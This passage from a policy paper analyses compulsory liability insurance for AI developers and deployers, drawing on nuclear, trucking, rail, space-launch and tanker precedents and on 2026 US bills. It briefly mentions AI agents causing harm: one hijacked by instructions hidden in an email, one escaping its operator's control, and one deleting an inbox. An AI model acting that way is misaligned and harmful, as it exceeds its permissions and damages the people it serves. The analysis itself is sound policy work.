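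Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail. But Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve this. Requiring developers to carry insurance might help, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not run certain tests.

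The deployer wrote the agent's instructions, chose what the agent could control, and has only eleven customers to keep track of. But it has only $2 million, so a legislature choosing who should be liable has good reason to pick a party with more money. If the legislature is instead choosing who must insure, the deployer's lack of money is a reason to pick it. Shavell's argument for compulsory cover is strongest for a party with little money, since a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay $50 million without insurance.

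Compulsory insurance is much easier to enforce against developers than against operators. A regulator could check the policies of five or six frontier developers in an afternoon. Checking 40,000 operators would require a register and regular inspections, and some operators would still go uninsured, as some motorists do.

A legislature could also split the duty, as the European Parliament's 2020 draft did between frontend and backend operators. This matches how the parties share control, but they may pay for the same risk twice. Suppose a $50 million accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is $500,000. If the developer and the deployer must each carry $50 million of cover, and each insurer fears that a court will make its customer pay everything, the two premiums could add up to $1 million. Insurers would charge less if they could predict how courts would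 divide the loss, but there are few precedents.

Layering the deployer's and developer's policies would remove much of the overlap between them. The deployer's policy could pay the first $5 million of any loss, and the developer's policy could pay the next $45 million. Insurers already divide large commercial risks this way.

### Channelling

Nuclear law avoids the overlap by channelling all liability for an accident to the plant's operator. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, two treaties from the early 1960s, victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, and only the operator has to carry insurance.

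Channelling all liability to one company means that victims need to bring only one claim and do not have to find out which company made the mistake. It also makes better use of the money that insurers are willing to risk. Suppose insurers are prepared to lose a total of $600 million on any one AI accident. If the developer, its cloud provider and the deployer all need policies, insurers can offer each of them only $200 million, because one accident might lead to claims on all three. If a court then holds only the developer liable, its policy pays the victims at most $200 million. With channelling, insurers could offer the developer the full $600 million in cover.

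Making the developer solely liable removes a reason for everyone else to take care. If a model's developer were solely liable for an AI agent that ran a warehouse's refrigeration, the warehouse could dismiss its night technician without risking a lawsuit over spoiled goods. Trout's 2024 proposal for exclusive developer liability has this weakness. The weakness matters less in nuclear power, where a public regulator supervises the plant and the operator can inspect the parts it buys. An AI developer, by contrast, may have thousands of customers whose premises it has never seen.

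American nuclear law uses a milder version, in which a court can still hold a supplier liable but the operator's insurance pays on the supplier's behalf. An AI statute could copy this and also let the insurer recover some of the money from a careless supplier or customer. That would restore their incentive to take care, but they would then want their own insurance, which would bring back the duplication. India's 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from the suppliers of defective parts, and for years foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there.

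### Indemnity clauses

Contracts can undo a legislature's choice. An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another party's losses, including what that party must pay outsiders. Suppose the developer's contract requires the refrigeration company to indemnify the developer for any claim involving the agent. The owners of the goods sue the developer and collect $50 million. The developer then demands $50 million from the company, which has $2 million and goes bankrupt.

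The victims are still paid, but the more the developer can recover from its customers under the clause, the less incentive it has to make the model safer. The clause could also divert compulsory insurance from its purpose. If the law had required the refrigeration company to carry a $10 million policy, and the policy covered its promise to reimburse the developer, the $10 million would go to the rich developer. However, many liability policies exclude debts that the policyholder took on only by contract, so the company might have no cover for the promise.

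Some indemnities are useful. If a warehouse promises to keep its alarm working and to pay for any loss caused by switching it off, the cost falls on the party that controls the alarm. Indemnities do the most harm when a small customer takes on the risk of a model it cannot test or change. A legislature can forbid them, but a developer can still recover its expected losses by raising its prices.

### Applying the tests to four cases

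Most of the tests favour making the developer carry the insurance when customers reach a closed model through the developer's interface. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can monitor how people use it, correct a fault or cut off a customer. This case, which includes the refrigeration agent, would suit a large policy for the developer and a smaller one for any operator that lets the model control something valuable or dangerous.

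It is harder to decide who should insure an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a clinic downloads one, trains it further on the clinic's own records, and runs it on its own computers, the original developer cannot monitor or recall that copy. A developer that gave the model away also cannot pass the premium on to users through the price. The clinic controls the system and is easy to find, so it is the better party to carry insurance for everyday accidents. But a criminal who downloads the same model will not buy a policy, which leaves the developer as the only realistic source of cover for a catastrophe.

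Bills differ on when fine-tuning should shift liability. The *AI LEAD Act*, a product liability bill now before the US Senate, would treat a clinic that fine-tunes a model as a developer if it deliberately changed the model's purpose, function or design in a way that the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would leave liability with the original developer after routine fine-tuning. The original developer would also remain liable after any change that it should have known the release would make possible, which probably includes removing the model's safety training. A clinic would need much less insurance under the institute's bill if fine-tuning were its only contribution to the harm.

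The tests identify a different party when an agent combines parts from several suppliers. Suppose an accountancy firm buys an agent that uses one company's model, another's planning software and a third's payment tool. The agent sends $400,000 of a client's money to a fraudster. The model misread an invoice, the planning software skipped a check, and the payment tool accepted a new account number without requiring anyone to confirm it.

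Even establishing what happened can be difficult. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li recalls that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and that reconstructing exactly what it did and why was not straightforward. Li thinks such losses are hard to price because records are thin and the agents' behaviour is unpredictable. If every supplier had its own insurer, the insurers might spend more on arguing about the cause than the client had lost. The company that assembled the agent is a better choice to carry the insurance. It picked the parts, can test them together and can insist that suppliers keep logs. It could also buy one policy that covers all its suppliers, as the owners of large construction projects often do for their contractors.

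A developer based abroad may be rich and well informed but out of reach of a victim's lawyers. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept court papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country. But the agent would only accept the papers, so a victim who won might still have to collect the money through a foreign court. A policy from an insurer that operates in the United States would solve this problem. The EU already has a similar rule for aviation, which requires insurance from anyone who flies in its airspace.

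The AI LEAD Act also lets a court hold the American deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is in court and can pay any likely judgment, unless the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. A start-up that builds on a foreign model would therefore have good reason to ask its supplier for proof of insurance. Without that proof, it might need to insure itself against faults in a model it cannot inspect.

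### The American dispute of 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make the creators of AI liable for what they build (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, according to Eastland.

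It is unclear how much liability this would leave to insure. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In such cases, a liability policy would have no claims to pay.

The White House has also proposed a framework for federal legislation. As The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Under this approach, a developer might need cover for an agent that switched off the cooling by mistake, but not for one that did so on a criminal's instructions. If an attacker had hidden those instructions in an email the agent read, insurers and victims would probably argue over whether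 that counted as misuse.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Insurers could cover the civil damages, but generally not criminal penalties. Because the bill would make both parties liable, they could each end up paying to insure the same risk.

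Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

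The owners of the spoiled goods would benefit from such a rule because, as outsiders, they could claim from the developer without proving that it was careless. The developer's insurer could also price the risk more easily, since it would not have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable. Neither Wu nor Stanciuc mentions a duty to insure. If Congress added one, the developer would be the most sensible party to bear it.

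The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants states to make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Its model bill, which Tsalidis drafted, covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. Deployers, operators, toolmakers and universities would be exempt.

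This resembles channelling, but the exemption applies only to claims under the bill itself. A victim could still sue a careless deployer under ordinary law, so deployers would have a reason to take care and would need insurance. Insurers would then have to set money aside for both parties.

The threshold would be awkward for insurers because harm within any twelve months can be added together to reach it. Suppose one developer's models cause 60 deaths in March and 45 in November. The March deaths alone would not count as a catastrophe under the bill, but the November deaths would bring the total to 105 and make the developer strictly liable for all of them. If the developer had changed insurers in July, its old insurer might discover months later that it owed far more than it had expected.

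Developers who release a model's weights would be exposed for even longer. They would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of the release, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. If a developer released a model's weights in January 2027, victims of a catastrophe in December 2031 could still sue in late 2037. Liability policies normally run for one year, so a state that wanted to be sure victims would be paid would have to require cover that continued even if the developer went out of business.

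The bill does not require anyone to carry insurance, and one clause could even prevent developers from buying it. The clause voids any contract term that requires anyone other than a frontier developer "to indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer against liability under the bill. It is meant to protect customers from the indemnity clauses described above, but a liability policy is also a contract in which the insurer promises to indemnify and defend the developer. A court would probably not apply the clause to insurance, because the bill's findings cite only contracts with providers and deployers as a problem. Still, a state that wanted to combine the bill with compulsory insurance should add an exception for insurers.

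The institute's companion bill on product liability avoids this problem because its ban covers only promises by companies that help to make, supply or use the model. The bill also applies to smaller accidents. It makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct contributed to it, so all three would have liability to insure.

The institute itself seems doubtful about insurance for catastrophes. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that a single failure of a powerful model could cause more harm than any insurer could cover. Even if so, a policy could still pay part of the loss.

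The Illinois General Assembly's failed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, took nearly the opposite approach to catastrophes. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety documents and follow its own safety protocol before releasing the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

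The shield applied to weapons of mass destruction, and to acts that a model carried out without meaningful human intervention and that would be crimes if a person committed them. If such an act seriously injured 100 people, the bill's threshold, the shield would protect a developer that had met the conditions, even if it had been careless. People injured in smaller accidents could still sue for carelessness. Insurers would therefore have had plenty of smaller accidents to cover, but above the threshold they would have covered only claims of recklessness, since they do not normally pay for intentional harm.

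Deployers had no such protection under SB 3444. After the largest accidents, victims would have had to seek compensation from companies as small as the refrigeration firm. For those victims to receive any money, Illinois would have needed to require deployers to carry insurance.

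## How much cover to require

After deciding who must insure, a legislature has to set an amount of cover or a way to calculate it. Existing laws do this in several ways, and the resulting amounts can differ enormously. To compare them, suppose we knew an AI developer's risks more precisely than anyone knows a real developer's. On average, it will cause a $50 million accident once in 10 years, a $2 billion accident once in 100 years and a $50 billion disaster once in 1,000 years. Its losses average $75 million a year, two-thirds of which comes from the $50 billion disaster. Insurers will sell it at most $1 billion of cover.

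### A fixed sum in the statute

The simplest method is to write a fixed amount into the law, as the US Congress did for lorries in 1980. Since January 1985, companies that carry ordinary freight between states for hire have needed at least $750,000 of cover. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) reports to Congress every four years on whether this is enough. In its latest report, FMCSA (2026) calculated that the minimum would have reached about $2.2 million by 2024 if it had kept pace with consumer prices other than food and energy, and $3.7 million if it had kept pace with medical costs, which make up much of an injury claim.

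The old minimum of $750,000 still covers nearly all crashes. A government study in 2013 estimated that fewer than 1% of crashes involving commercial vehicles cost more than that. But those few crashes account for a large share of the total cost. The Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, examined 8,692 settlements from 2005 to 2011. If every company had carried only $750,000 of cover, 42% of the total cost of those settlements would have been above the limit. Most hauliers buy a little more cover than the law requires. In data from two large insurers, 83% of policies for heavy lorries had a limit of $1 million.

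FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking's multi-million dollar insurance gap* points out that $750,000 is less than 1.5% of the $51 million median "nuclear" verdict (an exceptionally large jury award). That comparison exaggerates the problem because the median covers corporate defendants in all industries and excludes ordinary awards.

Congress has repeatedly considered raising the minimum or linking it to inflation but has never done either, according to Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* (2026). Representative Jesús García tried again in April 2026 with the U.S. Congress' *Fair Compensation for Truck Crash Victims Act* (2026), and in May he offered the same text as an amendment to a transport bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (2026) would raise the minimum to $5 million and adjust it for medical inflation every five years. It puts the modern equivalent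 of $750,000 at $5.8 million, a figure that is higher mainly because it counts from 1980 instead of 1985. By November, Congress still had not passed a long-term transport law, and Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) called for the next Congress to abandon the existing bill.

The regulator says it cannot properly judge what the minimum should be because many settlements are confidential and insurers have refused its requests for claims data. It dropped an earlier attempt to revise the minimum in 2017 for similar reasons. A legislature that sets a fixed sum for AI could avoid this problem by requiring insurers to report their claims from the start.

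The García amendment also quotes a national commission that in 1979 recommended a minimum of $1 million, or whatever other amount would make insurers inspect hauliers on site. On this view, the minimum should be large enough for the insurer to care about the risk, even if it does not cover every loss.

### A sum per victim or per event

A law can also set the minimum for each injured person or for each accident. The EU's 2021 revision of its motor insurance law let member states choose between minimums of €1.3 million per injured person and €6.45 million per accident. If a coach crash seriously injures 40 people, the first option provides up to €52 million and the second provides up to €6.45 million.

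A sum per victim treats people equally in small and large accidents, but the insurer cannot know the most it might have to pay. Such a sum is also hard to apply to AI accidents that cause only financial losses. If an agent damages the systems of 8,000 firms, the statute would need to specify whether the victims are the firms, their customers or both.

Canada set minimum insurance sums per event for its railways after a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 and killed 47 people. The railway had too little insurance to pay for the damage and went bankrupt, according to the Fund for Railway Accidents Involving Designated Goods' *The Need to Strengthen the Liability and Compensation Regime for Rail*. Before the change, Canadian law set no minimum. The regulator reviewed each railway's cover case by case before issuing its certificate (Canadian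 Underwriter, *Ottawa proposes new insurance requirements for railways hauling crude oil*, 2015).

Parliament replaced this discretion in 2015 with four classes, which now stand in the Government of Canada's *Canada Transportation Act* (1996):

| What the railway carries in a year | Minimum cover per accident |
|---|---|
| Little or no dangerous cargo | C$25 million |
| Under 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, under 4,000 tonnes of goods that are toxic to inhale, or at least 40,000 tonnes of other dangerous goods | C$100 million |
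| 100,000 to 1.5 million tonnes of crude oil, or 4,000 to 50,000 tonnes of toxic goods | C$250 million |
| At least 1.5 million tonnes of crude oil, or at least 50,000 tonnes of toxic goods | C$1 billion |

Railways in the two middle classes needed only half these sums for the first year, from June 2016, which gave them time to find the extra cover.

Yearly tonnage is an odd basis for setting the cover required per accident. An oil train can do the same damage to a town whether its owner runs ten such trains a year or a thousand, but the first railway needs C$100 million of cover and the second C$1 billion. Running more trains makes an accident more likely but no more severe. The tonnage classes make more sense as a guide to what each railway can afford. The sums also reflect the Lac-Mégantic disaster, and Parliament has not changed them since 2015. If legislators waited for a comparable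 AI disaster before setting the sums for AI operators, the first victims would be left without adequate cover.

### Maximum probable loss

Before a launch, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculates how much insurance the company needs for each licence. *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls this sum the maximum probable loss, the largest loss "reasonably expected" to result from the launch. For harm to outsiders, a loss counts as reasonably expected if it has at least a one in ten million chance of occurring, so the worst possible accident may cost more than the maximum probable loss.

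The agency works out the sum in six steps:

1. It lists the ways the rocket could fail at each stage of the flight and estimates the probability of each.
2. It works out where debris would fall, and how many people and buildings are there.
3. It uses physical models to estimate casualties and damage, treating people in the open separately from people indoors.
4. It adds repair costs to a figure of $3 million for each casualty, meaning anyone killed or seriously injured.
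5. It simulates a large number of accidents and finds the level of loss that has only a one in ten million chance of being exceeded.
6. It orders the company to insure for that amount, up to a maximum of $500 million or the most cover the world market sells at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

If claims exceed the required cover, the federal government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989.

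The threshold used in this calculation was partly a policy choice. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a committee of aerospace companies recounts how the threshold was chosen. In 1996, the agency considered one in a million. Launches from government sites were already so safe that, at that threshold, their maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have needed insurance. The agency did not believe Congress had intended this, so it chose one in ten million.

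The committee wants to change the threshold to one in a million. It reported that required sums are often around $100 million, and thought that companies across the industry probably could not obtain $300 million to $400 million. Its members would benefit from smaller sums, but they are right that the threshold did not come from actuarial evidence. The American launches since 1986, about 1,000 in all, have injured no outsiders. That is reassuring, but 1,000 launches are far too few to test an estimate of one in ten million.

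The figure of $3 million per casualty has not changed since 1986 either. The US disaster agency FEMA valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. If a launch's required cover depends entirely on casualties, using FEMA's value would raise a $100 million requirement to $250 million, even though the launch would be no more dangerous.

Harm from AI would be much harder to estimate. The laws of physics limit where debris can fall, and the agency can count the people below. Cover for an orbital launch can end about 30 days after ignition, while customers may use an AI model for years and connect it to things its developer never considered. The method could work for the refrigeration agent, because an engineer could list the ways it might stop the cooling, but nobody can yet list the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm.

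### What insurers will sell

Another approach is to require as much cover as private insurers offer at a reasonable price. The launch rule uses this as one of its upper limits, and American nuclear law sets the first layer of a power station's cover in a similar way. In AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for compulsory cover for what he calls the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for, and other measures for larger harms.

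The main advantage of this rule is that developers can comply with it. But the amount of cover insurers will sell is a poor measure of the harm a company can do. Standard space policies exclude nuclear material, so a launch company can't buy cover for a nuclear-powered spacecraft. The aerospace committee wants the government to pay such claims from the first dollar. If every insurer excluded biological weapons from its AI policies, a rule that followed the market would not require developers to insure against them.

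Someone also has to decide what price is reasonable. At the prices insurers suggested to Trout, a $1 billion policy would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. The insurer would pay out an average of $16 million a year on that policy for the hypothetical developer. A regulator might call the price unreasonable and lower the requirement, or accept that insurers need a large margin when they do not know how likely a claim is.

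### A sum that rises with tested capabilities

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed strict liability for AI developers and a form of punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses. The framework also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

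A law might base the required cover on a model's capabilities, with $50 million required if tests found no dangerous ones, $500 million if the model could break into well-defended networks, and $1 billion if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. No country requires AI insurance on this basis. American lorry rules already vary the requirement by cargo, and hauliers of the most hazardous materials need $5 million of cover instead of $750,000.

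Tests are a better guide to danger than a model's size, but test scores do not measure harm in dollars. Developers would also save money if their models scored low, so they might not try hard to find out what a model can do. A model can also become more dangerous after testing, when customers give it new tools.

Weil argues in AI Frontiers that a government could set minimum cover without judging which models are safe. That would be difficult if the minimum depended on a model's dangerous capabilities, unless the government let someone else do the testing. Weil also suggests that insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds capabilities that earlier tests had missed. The government could also reset the developer's minimum after any of these events.

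Weil's punitive damages are meant for risks that no policy can cover. Like Hanson, Weil would have courts charge for these risks early, when a smaller, related accident occurs. Suppose the invented developer has a $1 billion policy and few assets of its own. The $50 billion disaster would leave $49 billion unpaid, an expected loss of $49 million a year. If courts could charge for this only after the $50 million accidents, which happen once a decade, they would have to add $490 million to each award.

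Weil explained in an online discussion that the extra damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. They might apply if an agent escaped its operator's control, but not if a chatbot misquoted prices. Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent catastrophes. The formula should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are related.

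Courts would have the most difficulty estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the $50 billion disaster were a once-in-10,000-years event, the punitive damages would be $49 million instead of $490 million, and a jury would have no reliable way to choose between the two figures. Hanson's formula for near misses avoids that estimate by multiplying the actual harm, but its multiplier is arbitrary. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the article, that these proposals are much more controversial than the article's account of existing law.

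### The five methods applied to one developer

The table shows what each method would require of the invented developer. It assumes the worst disaster would have 20,000 victims and uses yearly probabilities for maximum probable loss.

| Method | Cover required | Can the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 million per victim | $20 billion | No |
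| Maximum probable loss, threshold of 1 in 50 | $50 million | Yes |
| Maximum probable loss, threshold of 1 in 100 | $2 billion | No |
| Maximum probable loss, threshold of 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | No |
| Maximum probable loss, with the $500 million maximum for space launches and a threshold of 1 in 100 or stricter | $500 million | Yes |
| What insurers will sell | $1 billion | Yes |
| Tested capabilities, using the three levels above | $50 million to $1 billion | Yes |

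The highest required sum is a thousand times the lowest, although the company and its risks are the same in every row. Both figures come from the maximum probable loss method. Moving its threshold from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 makes the required sum forty times larger, so whoever sets the threshold largely decides how much cover the company must carry.

None of the policies the developer can buy would cover most of its expected losses. Of the $75 million in losses expected each year, the $100 million policy would pay an average of $6.1 million and the $1 billion policy $16 million. But the larger policy would give the insurer a much better reason to investigate how the two larger accidents might happen, because they account for more than two-thirds of its expected payments under that policy, compared with less than a fifth under the smaller one. The 1979 commission wanted the insurers of lorries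 to do this kind of investigation.

A sensible starting point is to require this developer to buy as much cover as insurers will sell. A legislature would still need another arrangement for the remaining $49 billion.

### Costing AI disasters in advance

Most of these methods work better if someone has estimated what a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers estimate this cost every year, as it already does for terrorism.

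After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers calculate the total losses and how much they and the government would pay. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the relevant markets have had to take part. An outside statistical firm combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see any one company's figures.

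In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service recovers. An earlier exercise modelled an attack on nuclear power stations that released a lot of radioactive material, and estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

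Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial meltdown or an infrastructure collapse. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory, arguing that analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they have not thought of, and too often judge future risks only from past ones. Inventing scenarios and then estimating their losses would address both problems, and might also reveal precautions that developers could take immediately.

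The essay concedes that losses from AI disasters could be harder to estimate than losses from terrorist attacks, because AI disasters might spread worldwide or set off further disasters. But it argues that insurers already know how to estimate the kinds of damage a bioweapon or cyberattack causes, whether or not AI was involved. This argument is good for those two cases, but weaker for an accident unlike anything insurers have seen.

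The terrorism exercise also estimates the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. From a similar exercise, a regulator could learn that a certain AI disaster would cost $50 billion, but not whether to expect one every 100 years or every 10,000. The regulator would need that frequency to calculate a maximum probable loss. The exercise would still be useful for choosing a fixed sum or deciding how much government support to plan for, and it would be cheap.

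### What else the law must specify

Two policies with the same limit can leave victims with very different amounts, partly because some limits apply to each accident and others to a whole year. If a developer with a $1 billion yearly limit causes a $2 billion accident in March, the policy has nothing left for the victims of a $50 million accident in October. The launch rules require a separate limit for each occurrence. Canada's railway minimums also apply per accident, but the Canadian Transportation Agency's *Insurance Requirements for Federally Regulated Freight Railway Companies* warns that companies sharing a group policy can use up each other's cover. The agency must suspend or cancel the certificate of a railway that no longer has enough cover.

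Legal costs can also reduce what victims receive. Professional liability and cyber policies often pay the policyholder's lawyers out of the limit, while general liability policies usually pay them in addition to the limit. If legal costs come out of the developer's $100 million limit and it spends $30 million defending a claim, only $70 million remains for the victims. A statute can prevent this by requiring that the full minimum be available for damages.

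A large deductible can make a policy useless after a smaller accident. If a developer's $1 billion policy has a $100 million deductible, the victims of a $50 million accident must collect everything from the developer, which may be bankrupt. Space launch insurers must pay from the first dollar unless the launch company has put the deductible in escrow or can show that it has money free to pay claims. They must also pay even if the company has broken the policy's terms or stopped paying premiums. That protects victims, but it deprives insurers of one way to make policyholders take care.

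The lorry minimum shows why a fixed sum should rise with inflation. Under the launch rules, the government's $1.5 billion layer rises with inflation but the $500 million maximum for private insurance does not, so the government's potential share of a large loss grows every year.

For AI, growth in use may matter more than prices, because a developer's customers can multiply within a year. Canada's regulator classifies each railway by its current or forecast tonnage, whichever is higher. It also counts dangerous goods that other companies carry over the railway's tracks. An AI regulator could similarly reset each developer's minimum cover every year and count customers who use the developer's models through other companies' products.

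Finally, the law should make clear whether the minimum cover is also the most a company can owe. American lorry operators can owe more than their minimum. A Canadian railway is liable without fault for accidents involving crude oil, but only up to its minimum cover, unless it caused the accident intentionally or recklessly or another law makes it liable for more. A fund financed by oil shippers can pay victims for losses above the railway's limit.

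Such a limit, like the ceilings in the European Parliament's 2020 draft, weakens a rich company's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose the invented developer has $20 billion in assets as well as its $1 billion policy, and can halve the chance of the $50 billion disaster. This would reduce expected losses by $25 million a year. The precaution would save the developer and its insurer together $10.5 million a year without a ceiling, but only $500,000 if the developer's liability ends at $1 billion.

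## Who may issue the cover and who approves them

Insurance protects victims only to the extent that the insurer can pay. Suppose the law requires the refrigeration company to carry $10 million of cover, and the company buys the cheapest policy it can find, from an offshore insurer with $1 million in capital. After the accident, the insurer goes bankrupt too. The owners of the spoiled goods collect at most $3 million, instead of the nearly $12 million they would have received from a sound insurer and the company together.

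The company had no reason to choose the stronger insurer, because either certificate would have satisfied the law and the extra money would have gone to strangers. A legislature that makes insurance compulsory therefore has to decide which insurers may issue it.

### How oil tankers prove their cover

Governments have dealt with this problem at sea for decades. Under an international convention on oil pollution, which dates from 1969 and took its present form in 1992, the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another security. The approval system has four steps:

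1. The insurer sends a document confirming the cover to the country where the ship is registered.
2. That country's government checks the cover and issues a certificate naming the ship, the owner, the insurer and the dates.
3. The ship carries the certificate, and the government keeps a copy with its shipping register.
4. Every country in the convention must make sure that ships using its ports have cover, wherever they are registered.

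The convention also lets victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurer may refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill deliberately, but not because the owner went bankrupt or broke the policy's terms. An insurer that wants to end the cover early must give the government three months' notice.

The system depends on the government that issues the certificate. If another country doubts that an insurer can pay, it can ask that government for consultations. But shipowners can choose where to register, and may prefer a country that checks insurers less carefully. A dozen well-known insurers cover most of the world's large ships, so officials seldom have to investigate an unfamiliar one, and when they do, they can miss a fraud. In 2025, journalists reported that Ro Marine, a small Norwegian company with no licence to sell insurance, had issued insurance papers to tankers carrying Russian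 oil. With AI, almost every insurer would be unfamiliar, since none has a long record of paying such claims.

### What to require of insurers and their policies

Accepting only insurers with a full state licence could leave frontier AI developers with no insurer to buy from. In the United States, unusual risks usually go to "surplus lines" insurers, which may sell cover that fully licensed insurers decline, and frontier AI would probably be such a risk. If the law accepts foreign insurers, it can require them to keep money in an American trust fund and appoint someone to receive court papers.

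Surplus lines insurers can generally qualify with $15 million of capital, which is far too little for an insurer selling a $1 billion policy. It makes more sense to tie the required capital to the size of the policy. Many states forbid an insurer to risk more than 10% of its surplus (its assets minus its debts) on a single customer. Under that limit, an insurer with a $2 billion surplus could keep $200 million of a $1 billion policy and would have to pass the other $800 million to reinsurers, which insure insurers.

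Officials therefore need to check the reinsurers as well. In 2023, several American insurers discovered that the bank guarantees behind reinsurance arranged by Vesttoo, an Israeli start-up, were forged. A developer could also get around Trout's bar on captives if a licensed insurer issued the policy and reinsured nearly all of it with the developer's own captive.

Requiring insurers to have a minimum credit rating would save officials some of this work, but insurers pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous.

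The law also has to stop exclusions from leaving victims unpaid. American lorry insurers add a standard promise to pay accident victims up to the legal minimum, even if the policy excludes the accident or the haulier broke its terms. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the haulier. If the refrigeration company's policy included such a promise and required a person to approve every shutdown, the owners of the goods would still receive up to $10 million if the company ignored that requirement. The insurer could recover little from a company with $2 million, so it would have a reason to check beforehand that someone was approving the shutdowns.

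In many American states, victims must win a judgment against the policyholder before they can collect from the insurer. A right to claim directly from the insurer would help victims if the policyholder had already closed, but insurers dislike it. When the United States introduced its own certificates for tankers in the 1990s, the insurers that covered most of the fleet refused to give guarantees that would let victims sue them directly, and new specialist companies provided the guarantees instead. A legislature that imposes strict terms on AI policies might likewise drive away the best-funded insurers.

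Notice before cancellation gives the regulator time to act. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Credit and Commercial Financing* (2025) requires a bond company to tell the state at least 30 days before cancelling certain bonds. Thirty days might be enough for the refrigeration company to find another policy, but it would hardly be enough for a developer that needs $1 billion of cover. The three months' notice that tanker insurers must give would be more realistic. The regulator also needs the power to make an uninsured developer withdraw its model, though this power would be useless if anyone can already download the model.

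Finally, officials and customers need a register of current policies. The public can look up an American trucking company's insurance online, and a warehouse manager should be able to check an AI operator's insurance the same way before letting its agent control the cooling.

### Who would approve AI insurers

No existing authority knows both insurance and frontier AI well.

| Possible approver | What it knows | What it lacks |
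|---|---|---|
| US state insurance commissioners | Insurers' finances, policy wording and handling of claims | AI specialists, and usually the power to review surplus lines insurers' prices and wording |
| US federal agencies | Frontier models, which the Commerce Department tests, and national insurance data, which the Treasury collects | A general power to license insurers |
| EU national supervisors | Insurers' capital, under rules common to the whole EU | AI specialists, and the power to approve premiums in advance |

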